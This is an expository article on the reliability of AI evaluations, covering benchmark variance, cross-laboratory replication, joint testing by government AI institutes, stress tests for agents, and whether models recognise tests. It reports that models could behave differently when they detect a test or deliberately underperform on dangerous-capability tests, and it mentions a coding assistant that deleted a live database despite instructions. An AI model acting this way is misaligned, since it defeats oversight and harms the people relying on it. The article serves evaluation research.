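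With nine benchmarks of 50 tasks each, a single scaffold, and the average estimates for all the other components, the reliability of the model ranking is 0.89 if the interaction is at the bottom of its interval and 0.58 if it is at the top. A second scaffold would improve reliability little in the first case and a great deal in the second. The finding that extra tasks soon stop helping is better supported, because it also rests on differences between benchmarks.

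HAL's data have many gaps. Only nine of the 54 models appear on every benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on just one. The analysis can handle missing combinations as long as shared models and scaffolds link the rest, but it can't correct for how people chose which combinations to run. When Hardy and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time, the estimates stayed broadly stable, though leaving out CORE-Bench Hard noticeably lowered the reliability. Most combinations of task, model and scaffold have only one run, so the data can't be used to separate random variation between runs from a real three-way interaction, or to decide how many repeats to run.

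Reliability also depends on which models are compared. In the illustration with 50 tasks and four scaffolds, reliability was 0.81. If the shop compared only the leading models and the variance among them was 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same test would have a reliability of 0.45. A benchmark can therefore become less reliable as the models it compares become more alike, even if its tasks stay the same.

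A high coefficient doesn't mean that the test measures the right thing. Kishore made the simulated marking models give extra credit for longer letters. This fault was consistent across models and wordings, so it counted as signal, and none of the reliability checks detected it. The marks also passed the usual tests of agreement with human markers. Kishore could detect the fault only by checking whether the gap between the models' marks and the human marks grew with the length of the letter.

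Hardy and colleagues explain that many combinations are missing from the data because agent evaluations are expensive. A small pilot can avoid such gaps by testing every combination. For example, five models could attempt the same 20 tasks in each of four scaffolds, with two runs of each combination, for a total of 800 runs. Repeating each combination separates run-to-run luck from the interactions, though four scaffolds would still give only a rough idea of how much scaffolds differ. A pilot in one laboratory can't measure differences between laboratories, and neither can HAL, because its runs all come from a single evaluation platform.

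## What does replication by another institution add?

Anyone who relies on a supplier's figure needs to know how much it would change if someone else did the testing. Suppose the shoe shop advertises that its refund agent handles 90% of requests correctly, and a university laboratory tests the same agent and gets 84%. Either may have made a mistake, or they may have measured slightly different things. Whether the laboratory can tell which explanation is right depends on what it reuses from the shop's test.

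### Five grades of replication

| What the second team does | What it reuses | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Rescores the same transcripts | The runs and tasks | Faulty or inconsistent judging |
| Reruns the same code | The code and tasks | A lucky result, omitted runs, dependence on the original computers |
| Reimplements the test from its description | The written method, often the tasks | Bugs in the code, choices nobody wrote down |
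| Builds new tasks for the same ability | The definition of the ability | Faulty, leaked or unrepresentative tasks |
| Tests at a new site | The system | Dependence on the original users, records or working habits |

Rescoring takes little work and needs no access to the agent. If the laboratory checks the shop's 100 saved conversations against the payment records and finds six refunds that the agent announced but never paid, it has explained the whole gap between 90% and 84% without running the agent again. It can do this only if the shop kept the conversations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and of any judging model, and to record the model version, the hosting provider and the exact version of the code.

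Rerunning the code shows whether the result depended on particular random draws, which is the purpose *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) gives for this level of reproducibility. But rerunning the same code on the same data can also repeat a wrong answer, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) warns.

Even a rerun of the same evaluation may not reproduce the original results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared format and public store for evaluation results, and used it to compare official HELM records with its own reruns of three models on 14 benchmarks. On one benchmark, the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows, so the same recipe picked an entirely different set of examples. On another, the Pythia models' official answers were blank and scored zero, while the reruns produced real answers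 with low scores. On a third, about 92% of the individual scores matched, and random sampling of the text might explain the mismatches.

Reimplementation, which means writing the code again from scratch, is more demanding. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) defines reproducibility as an independent team's ability to get the same results from the original team's documentation. Raff and colleagues call reimplementation labour-intensive, and the documentation is often too thin. They cite Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), who tried to repeat studies that predicted deaths in hospital and found that the published descriptions were not enough to collect comparable patient data.

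*Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* advises a team with new materials to repeat the original conditions before testing whether the conclusion extends to other conditions, so that the team can trace a disagreement to its cause. Rescoring and rerunning usually come first anyway because they take the least effort.

### What laboratories add to the error

Chemists estimate differences between laboratories by sending the same material to several of them. The standard method is in ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025). It treats each result as the sum of a general average, a shift that belongs to the laboratory and an error that belongs to the single run. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) sets out the resulting formula:

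reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

The formula assumes that runs vary by the same amount at every laboratory and that this variation is independent of the laboratory's shift. If p laboratories do n runs each, the standard error of the overall average is:

standard error = √[between-laboratory variance / p + repeatability variance / (p × n)]

Suppose the refund agent's average score varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 3 points, and its score varies between runs at the same laboratory with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The variances, 9 and 2.25, add up to 11.25, so the score from a single run at a single laboratory has a standard deviation of √11.25, or about 3.4 points.

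| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs at one laboratory | 10 | 3.0 points |
| Unlimited runs at one laboratory | Unlimited | 3.0 points |
| Two runs at each of five laboratories | 10 | 1.4 points |
| One run at each of ten laboratories | 10 | 1.1 points |

Dividing the same ten runs among five laboratories halves the error. A laboratory working alone can't get its error below 3 points, and it won't notice the problem because its own runs agree to within 1.5 points.

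The same figures show how far apart two results must be before the difference exceeds ordinary variation. Two runs at one laboratory will differ by less than about 4 points 95% of the time, while single runs at two laboratories may differ by up to about 9. The 6-point gap between the shop's 90% and the university's 84% would then be within the normal range for two laboratories.

Adding a laboratory costs more than adding a run. The rule for dividing a budget between tasks and runs also applies to laboratories and runs. If each laboratory costs $20,000 to bring in and each run costs $500, the best number of runs per laboratory is √[(20,000/500) × (2.25/9)], or about three.

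A decision that depends only on how agents compare with each other may need fewer laboratories. A laboratory that scores every agent 3 points low leaves their order unchanged, so only shifts that favour one agent over another matter.

The variance between laboratories is hard to estimate. If five laboratories' averages have a standard deviation of 3 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 8.6 points. In AI evaluation, it is unusual to have even two independent scores.

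### How often a second party reports a score

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. Often that party was not the model's developer but an outside source, such as a leaderboard. Scores that came only from developers were most common on agentic benchmarks, at 15.1%, and rare on safety benchmarks, at 0.8%.

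The audit also found 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of these groups, or 51.9%, the scores differed by more than 5%. Counting every pair with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% differed that much. Organisations also don't choose at random which results to repeat, so these figures don't show that half of all published scores would fail a replication.

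The threshold also does not account for chance. In the earlier example, the score from running a 100-task suite once per task had an error of 3.9 points, even with the tasks held fixed. If two laboratories ran that suite in exactly the same way, their scores would differ by more than 5 points over a third of the time.

Different set-ups cause part of the divergence. Batzner and colleagues cite two published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, which came from different evaluation programs, both working as designed. According to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023), the program behind the higher score checked the model's output for the letter of the right answer, while the other compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each option.

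Readers usually can't tell whether different settings explain a gap between a developer's score and an outsider's. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the few settings needed for a rerun. Temperature was missing from 93.9%, and the limit on output length from 95.6%. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider had covered, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers reported none.

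Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, the set of hard science questions, with scores from its own runs, and most matched closely. The comparison used each developer's best model that Epoch had run, and the models dated from 2023 to 2025. The close match is good evidence against routine exaggeration on that test, but settings can still affect scores. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes other tests by Epoch in which one model's score varied from 74% to 80% with the configuration. Developers and Epoch may both have chosen settings that suited the models. Agent benchmarks leave more to choose, including the scaffold, so close agreement on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that agent scores would also agree.

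### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have made some of the best-documented attempts to test the same models together. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, published by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the exercise.

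The UK, US and Singapore institutes all gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step through GSM8K's school mathematics problems, but their scores differed by more than 5 points. After sharing code and transcripts, they traced the gap to the software that extracted the final answer and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. If the UK and US scores stayed the same, the standard deviation between institutes fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

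The gap on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, had a different cause. The model scored 73.3 in the UK's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US's. The American team asked the model to reason and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the others used basic ones. The American score is closer to what the model can do with help, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get, so debugging couldn't settle which was right. The UK and US reported margins of 0.4 and 0.3 points, so neither would have suspected a nine-point gap from its own results.

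A second exercise looked at whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

The largest exercise tested agents and had two strands. The network published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

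| | Fraud and data leaks | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |
| Models tested | Two in the main test | Two, both open |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 119 from two benchmarks |
| Held common | Scaffold, two judging models, guide for human annotators | Temperature 0.7, ten runs per task, 2.5 million tokens per run, same tools |
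| Varied | Language and annotators; in the variations, the model, its size, the temperature or the judge's instructions | Temperature, token limit, prompt or tools |

Singapore ran all the main tests in the strand on fraud and data leaks, so this strand was mostly a shared scoring exercise. Institutes translated the tasks, and people at each institute judged the agents' behaviour in one to three languages. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English judgements.

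Annotators disagreed about what counted as harm, including whether unblocking a website is always unsafe and whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some marked every case as pass or fail, while others more readily marked cases as impossible to judge. Canada's annex gives the larger model a pass rate of 57.1% in English and France's gives 60%, perhaps because the two institutes counted unjudgeable cases differently.

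The judging models could not replace human judges. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the models' verdicts, averaged across languages, differed from the human ones in about 23% and 28% of cases. The models were usually more lenient.

The design makes the language comparisons hard to interpret. Each language had its own translation and mostly its own annotators, and each model attempted each task once. The larger model's pass rate was about 25 percentage points lower in Telugu than in English. Translated names may explain part of that gap, because the agents sometimes turned a name back into English letters and the software then found no match. Stricter Telugu annotators could also have widened it. To separate these causes, the institutes would need several annotators to judge the same transcripts in each language.

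In the cybersecurity tests, the three institutes first ran a common baseline and then changed settings one at a time. The benchmark had the largest effect on success. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no clear effect, and doubling the token limit barely increased success. Raising the temperature reduced one model's success but not the other's.

In the 2024 exercise, by contrast, small differences changed scores by five to ten points. The institutes had not aligned the details that caused the GSM8K gap, whereas they agreed on the settings for the cybersecurity strand in advance. Seah and colleagues also warn that they tested only two models and that their intervals were wide.

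The strand provides less evidence about differences between laboratories than its list of participants suggests. Its main statistical analysis includes terms for tasks, benchmarks, models and settings but none for the institute, so it can't estimate how much results vary between laboratories. The strand also shows why outsiders should read more than a summary. In the detailed results, higher temperature lowered the success of "Model E", but the report's list of key findings attributes the decline to "Model F", and UK AISI's summary does the same.

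### New test sets and new hospitals

A test built from new tasks can give a different score even when every rerun of the original test gives the same one. Researchers had compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for about a decade, and many suspected that the classifiers had become tuned to its test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. However, the classifiers' order hardly changed, and a classifier that beat another on the old set tended to beat it by more on the new one. This is evidence against tuning as the cause of the drop, because tuning should have made the newest classifiers lose the most accuracy.

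The replication therefore weakened the absolute claim and supported the relative one.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the new test set as well. Recht and colleagues had chosen photographs partly by how often human workers agreed with the label, but they had only a few workers' answers for each photograph. A photograph could look clearer than it was because those few happened to agree. Correcting for this explained most of the drop in accuracy, leaving about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. A replication has measurement errors of its own, so it should be checked as carefully as the original.

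Testing a system at a new site also means testing it on different people. Epic, which sells patient-record software, provided hospitals with a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company had reported an AUC, the ranking score used in the flight-delay study, of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they studied, the model raised alerts for 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

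Some of that gap may come from how each team decided who had sepsis and when it began. This hardly mattered to the Michigan hospitals, which needed to know whether the alerts would help their own staff. One poor result gives a hospital elsewhere a strong reason to test locally, but it doesn't show that the hospital would get the same result, because Michigan could be unusual.

Results from many sites depend less on any one clinic's patients or habits. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the AI system and 5.7 when they didn't. But radiologists chose when to use the system, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the two groups of women. The team also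 included employees of the system's maker, so the study was not an outside replication.

### Shared flaws and missing access

Laboratories can agree because they share a mistake. In the cybersecurity strand, the instructions for one task named the file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that people could open in a browser but the agents could not reach, and both models failed it all ten times. Any institute that reuses these tasks will reproduce the failures. In the interlaboratory formula, a flaw common to all laboratories becomes part of the general average but adds nothing to either variance, so the standard error can be tiny even when the score is badly wrong.

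New tasks can expose such flaws, and so can reading the transcripts. A keyword search suggested problems with the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts on the benchmark and 13% of the other's. These figures are upper limits on the share of failures the environment caused, since Seah and colleagues think a more capable model could have worked around many of these problems.

Evaluators can also create agreement by looking for errors only when their results differ. In the 2024 exercise, Singapore's low score prompted a search that found real faults. But if three institutes had made the same mistake, their scores would have matched and nobody would have looked. The international network's guidance creates a similar risk by advising evaluators to check early results against the developer's figures and investigate large gaps. This check can help catch a badly hosted copy of a model,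 but an evaluator who looks for bugs only until the numbers agree will drift towards the developer's figures. The guidance also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators settle their methods before testing. They could use it to commit to inspecting a sample of transcripts whatever the score.

Tests of hosted models are harder to replicate because the company may update or retire a version before anyone repeats the test. If the university gets a lower score six months after the shop, it may be testing a different version. Outsiders can keep an open model's weights and run them again later. If a closed model is retired, they can still rescore saved transcripts. A dated version name helps, but the hosting platform also matters. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of the results in their store either omitted the platform or listed it as unknown.

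Access is the hardest problem for closed models. Developers may refuse to share weights or internal settings, and evaluators have good reason to hide their questions, since published ones can end up in training data. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes one possible solution, a trial that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 of benchmarking proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments. In principle, an evaluator can use such an environment to test a proprietary model on secret questions without either side seeing the other's material. As with any secret benchmark, outsiders would find it harder to spot faulty questions.

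Some developers now let outside evaluators work inside the company, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that access produces useful results. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors run a model in the developer's preferred set-up and in a standard one, and publish both scores. This would have shown readers that the instructions, not the institutes, accounted for much of the SQuAD2.0 disagreement.

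Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold details such as test questions about biological weapons, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute advises evaluators with little money to ask first which results would change what they do next, and to begin with light tests. A retail chain considering the shoe shop's agent could begin by rescoring the 100 saved conversations. If the agent fails that check, the chain can reject it without paying for a rerun. If it passes, the chain still has to test it on requests from its own customers, because even a perfect rerun of the shop's suite would use only the requests the shop chose.

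## What do stress tests show that ordinary tests do not?

The shoe shop chose both the requests in its suite and the conditions for each run. In every run the customer wrote clear English, the payment service answered at once, and the order database used the date format the engineers expected. A 90% pass rate under those conditions doesn't show what the agent will do when one of them changes. Two agents that both pass 90% may also react differently to the same change. A large team, mostly from Google, demonstrated this problem in 2020 with the kinds of AI then in use.

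### Models that looked the same until conditions changed

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. These models may behave very differently on unfamiliar data. Ordinary test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so they don't reveal these differences, and the developer gets one of the models by chance.

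The paper's simplest example is an epidemic forecast. The forecast depends on β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, nearly everyone can still catch the disease, and cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D. If β is 0.3 and D is 5, cases grow by about 10% a day. They grow just as fast if β is 0.15 and D is 20, so the first weeks of data fit both versions equally well. But at the peak, 6% of the population is infected at once in the first version and 30% in the second.

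To look for the same problem in large networks, the researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 with the same data and code, changing only the random seed. They confirmed that the copies were equally accurate on ImageNet's ordinary test photographs, then tested them on strongly corrupted versions of those photographs and on ObjectNet, a separate set that shows everyday objects in unusual settings.

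| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies lost different amounts of accuracy on corrupted photographs, and the differences were by far the largest on pixelated ones. The experiment therefore showed that some copies were more robust than others, as well as that corrupted photographs are harder. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted photographs, so a developer who kept the copy with the best ordinary score would not reliably get a robust one.

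However, the corruptions were at their strongest setting, and a classifier with 20% accuracy is useless for most purposes regardless of its seed. On ObjectNet's more natural photographs, the spread was only about twice the ordinary spread. Pairs of copies disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet photographs and on 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. But models that make more mistakes also have more chances to disagree.

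The medical examples are closer to real use. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera not used in the training data than on the ordinary test set. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier differed in how evenly they performed across skin types, so one copy could have passed a fairness audit that another copy, trained the same way, would have failed. This result is tentative because only one skin type showed more variation than chance would readily explain.

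D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies only to the trained copy that was tested, and that claims about a design or training method require testing several copies. A stress test of the shoe shop's model from last year is therefore weak evidence about this year's model, even if both pass 90% of the ordinary tests.

### Six things to change

Testers can sort stress tests by what they change. The right result depends on the kind of change, and testers should decide what that result is before they see any scores.

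| What changes | In the refund example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, with the same meaning | "zip's gone on these boots, only 5 wks old" | The same result |
| Tools | The payment service times out | A graceful decline, with a retry or a handover to a clerk |
| Format of the environment | The database writes "5 March" instead of "2026-03-05" | The same result |
| Population or date | Customers in a new country, or next winter's stock | A drop no larger than a limit set in advance |
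| Subgroup | Customers writing in a second language | Similar results in every group |
| Load | Ten times the usual number of customers | The same decisions up to a stated capacity, then longer waits but no wrong payments |

Rewording a request or changing its date format leaves the correct refund unchanged, so any drop in performance is a fault in the system. But when the payment service is broken, no agent can send money through it. An ordinary pass-or-fail rule would then give zero both to an agent that passes all 100 customers to a clerk and to one that falsely tells 40 of them their money is on its way, because neither completed a refund. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) would count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and stops or asks for human review. The shop could apply the same idea by scoring completed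 refunds, safe handovers and harmful actions separately.

Tests on a new population or a later date usually need new data, as when the flight-delay programs were tested on flights from 2007 or the sepsis model on patients in Michigan. These tests, like comparisons of subgroups, don't give the system the same task twice, so a difference in performance may come from a difference in the tasks. If the agent does worse with customers who write in a second language, those customers may also be asking about more complicated orders. The shop can check by having someone write each complaint in two versions, one as a native speaker would write it and one as a second-language speaker would.

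### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to measure several of these properties in AI agents. It takes four categories from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve measures under them. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Heading | Measure | What it captures |
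|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all pass or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | How steady the cost, time and similar quantities are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to ordinary accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data and tool formats change |
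| | Prompt | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks with 80% stated confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

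Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that passed. A task that passes all five runs scores 1, one that passes four scores 0.36, and one that passes three scores 0.04. A task that fails all five also scores 1, because the measure treats consistent failure the same as consistent success. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of passing each run will score 0.2 on average rather than zero, because chance produces uneven splits between passes and failures.

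The overall score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it because a good average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

The researchers tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated airline customers. The researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers then had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, with the abbreviations and typing mistakes of a hurried user. In other runs, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, or changed details such as date formats and field names.

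Outcome consistency was low for every model, meaning that agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Costs also varied between identical runs, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Most models scored close to 1 for robustness when tools failed or formats changed. Their scores differed much more when the wording changed. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, while an agent on the open web can misread a question slightly and start an entirely different search.

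Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to how often they succeeded. Their confidence also became a better guide to which tasks had succeeded on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the airline tasks, which matters to a shop that wants an agent to pay refunds.

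Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but do worse when a task is reworded. Much of the contrast may arise because the simulated failures were a milder stress than the rewording. In their published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent meets a fault only if all three retries fail, which has a probability of 10.5% (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Since only 20% of calls start with a fault, the agent would have to handle one in about 2% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls in a task would have about an 81% chance of meeting no faults. Rewording, by contrast, affects every task. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the high fault scores are weak evidence that agents can cope with a payment service that stays down.

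The study also used one scaffold per benchmark, so another scaffold might give a different profile. With only 26 airline tasks, small differences between models' robustness scores may be due to chance.

### When 22 results change and the score barely moves

The robustness measures compare total scores, so they can miss most of the results that a stress changes. Suppose the shop's agent passes 80 of 100 tasks with the original wording and 78 after a rewording. The ratio is 78/80, or 0.975, which is close to 1 even if 22 results have changed because 12 tasks that passed now fail and 10 that failed now pass.

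The shop can't tell from these two runs whether the rewording caused the changes, because results also vary when nothing is changed. In AgentLens, half of the programming cases gave mixed results over five identical runs. The shop needs several runs with each wording to count how often results change when the wording stays the same.

The comparison has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the agent's chance of passing a task with the original wording and q its chance with the new one. One run of each kind will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs with the original wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two with the new wording with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of those last two from the first leaves only the effect of the wording:

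disagreement between wordings − average disagreement within a wording = (p − q)²

Suppose two runs with the original wording typically differ on 21 tasks, and two with the new wording differ on 23. The average is 22, which is also the number of tasks whose results changed between wordings, so chance explains all of the changes. If the numbers are 12 and 14 instead, the average is 13, and the rewording accounts for the other nine changes. Nine in 100 means the average squared shift in a task's chance of success is 0.09, the same as if every task's chance moved by 30 percentage points, some up and some down. The average score fell by only two points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled.

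In the first case, the engineers should make the agent steadier. In the second, they should read the tasks whose results changed and find out which words the agent reacted to. Counts from single pairs of runs are too rough to tell the two cases apart, so the shop should average about five runs of each wording. It should also try several rewordings, because one may contain an odd phrase that no customer would use.

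### What a ratio capped at 1 conceals

Rabanser and colleagues calculate robustness as accuracy under stress divided by ordinary accuracy, and they record any result above 1 as 1. The cap keeps all twelve measures on the same scale and prevents a lucky run from counting as extra robustness. But if a rewording raises the shop's passes from 80 to 88, the ratio of 1.1 is recorded as 1, the same as if the rewording had made no difference. That score hides the agent's sensitivity to wording, which the engineers could use to improve their instructions.

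Capping the ratio at 1 also biases it downward. In the example with 22 changed results, the ratio has a standard error of about 0.06, so a perfectly robust agent would sometimes get 0.95 and sometimes 1.05. The cap lowers 1.05 to 1 but leaves 0.95 unchanged, so the agent's average score over many repeats would be about 0.98. Scores slightly below 1 are therefore expected even when the stress has no effect.

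Pooling several rewordings hides more. If an agent passes 80 tasks with the original wording and 88, 84, 80, 76 and 72 with five rewordings, the average is 80 and the ratio is 1, although the agent passes eight fewer tasks with one of the rewordings. The ratio also leaves out the level of performance. An agent that falls from 90 passes to 81 gets 0.9, while one that stays at 50 gets 1, yet most buyers would prefer the first even at 81.

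Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by members of the same team, urges evaluators to report worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures as well as averages. For the shop, a useful report would give the ordinary score, the uncapped score under each stress, and how many results changed under stress compared with how many change between identical runs.

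### Sampled conditions and selected ones

Testers can sample the conditions for a stress test from real use or select them because they expect trouble. Sampled conditions can support an estimate of average performance. Suppose the shop's records show that the payment service times out in 2% of conversations, and the agent succeeds in 50% of those and 92% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 0.98 × 92% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 91.2%.

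If a tester instead writes 200 messages to trick the agent and gets it to accept a forged receipt with 30 of them, the shop has 30 examples to learn from. The 15% success rate doesn't measure how often fraud will happen in the shop, because the tester could have doubled or halved it by writing different messages. To estimate its losses, the shop would need to know how often real customers send such messages.

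Deliberately choosing test conditions is still the practical way to find rare failures. If a dangerous situation arises in one conversation in 1,000, the shop would have to sample about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who creates the situation can study it 100 times in an afternoon. Pan and colleagues recommend testing representative conditions first, then concentrating on the boundaries where failures become more likely or more severe. They also insist that a failure rate must be reported with the range of operating conditions and a count of exposure, such as miles driven or tool calls made.

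The best source of stress-test conditions is the job the system will do. D'Amour and colleagues, quoted in Datanami (2020), suggest that developers build stress tests around an application's requirements instead of standardising on particular benchmarks. A medical system, for example, might need to work in later years, for other groups of patients, or under different hospital routines. The same researchers, quoted in Discover's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning*, call good coverage of possible failures "a major challenge". Testers can only choose conditions that someone has thought of, so a system that passes every test may still have an unknown weakness.

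A stress test can also make a comparison unfair if its conditions were chosen to hurt one of the systems. In a mathematical analysis of a simple network, D'Amour and colleagues showed that a small shift in the data, chosen to hurt one model, could triple that model's error while barely affecting a second model with the same error on ordinary data. If the shop collects devious messages by attacking one supplier's agent and then tries the same messages on a rival's, the first agent will probably look worse than it is. The shop should attack both agents with equal effort, or choose the messages without looking at how either responds.

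### Are the stresses realistic?

A developer whose system does badly on a stress test may object, sometimes rightly, that nobody would ever meet such conditions. The 2020 image tests at maximum corruption are open to that complaint. Recent agent tests may have the opposite problem of leaving out conditions that do occur. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the faults and format changes they test don't include everything agents meet in practice, such as changes to a database's structure, new versions of a tool and altered document layouts.

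Rewordings have a different weakness, since they may change the meaning. In one published example, a customer who didn't want travel insurance became one who said to "skip any add-ons like insurance". An agent that then left out a paid seat upgrade would be following the new instruction correctly. The example comes from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results. The researchers' automatic filter removes formatting debris and very short texts, so it wouldn't catch a change like this. People should compare a sample of the rewordings with the originals before blaming the agent for a lower score.

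There is little direct evidence that stress tests predict failures in use. Rabanser and colleagues list three real incidents, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. They argue that their measures could have revealed the weakness behind each incident before release. This is plausible, but they argue it in hindsight and didn't test the three products. Stronger evidence would come from stress-testing several systems before release, predicting which ones would fail and how, and comparing the predictions with later records.

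The shop can avoid much of the argument by testing under conditions it has already faced. It can copy the phrasing of real complaints, replay the time-outs in its server logs and simulate the load of last year's winter sale.

### Models that recognise a test

Even realistic conditions may not produce realistic behaviour if a model can tell it is being tested. It might follow rules more carefully because it expects someone to check. It might also take more risks because a simulation has no real consequences, or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability.

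*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, then asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the interaction seemed to serve a practical need or to assess the system. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling the two kinds apart, measured by AUC, the ranking score from the flight-delay study. Guessing gives 0.5. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest one tested did best.

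These scores don't show that models recognise tests without prompting, because the questions raise the possibility of a test. Nor do they show that models act on that knowledge. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. How realistic a conversation seemed also depended partly on which model had written the replies, and all 12 models could have used such differences in style as clues.

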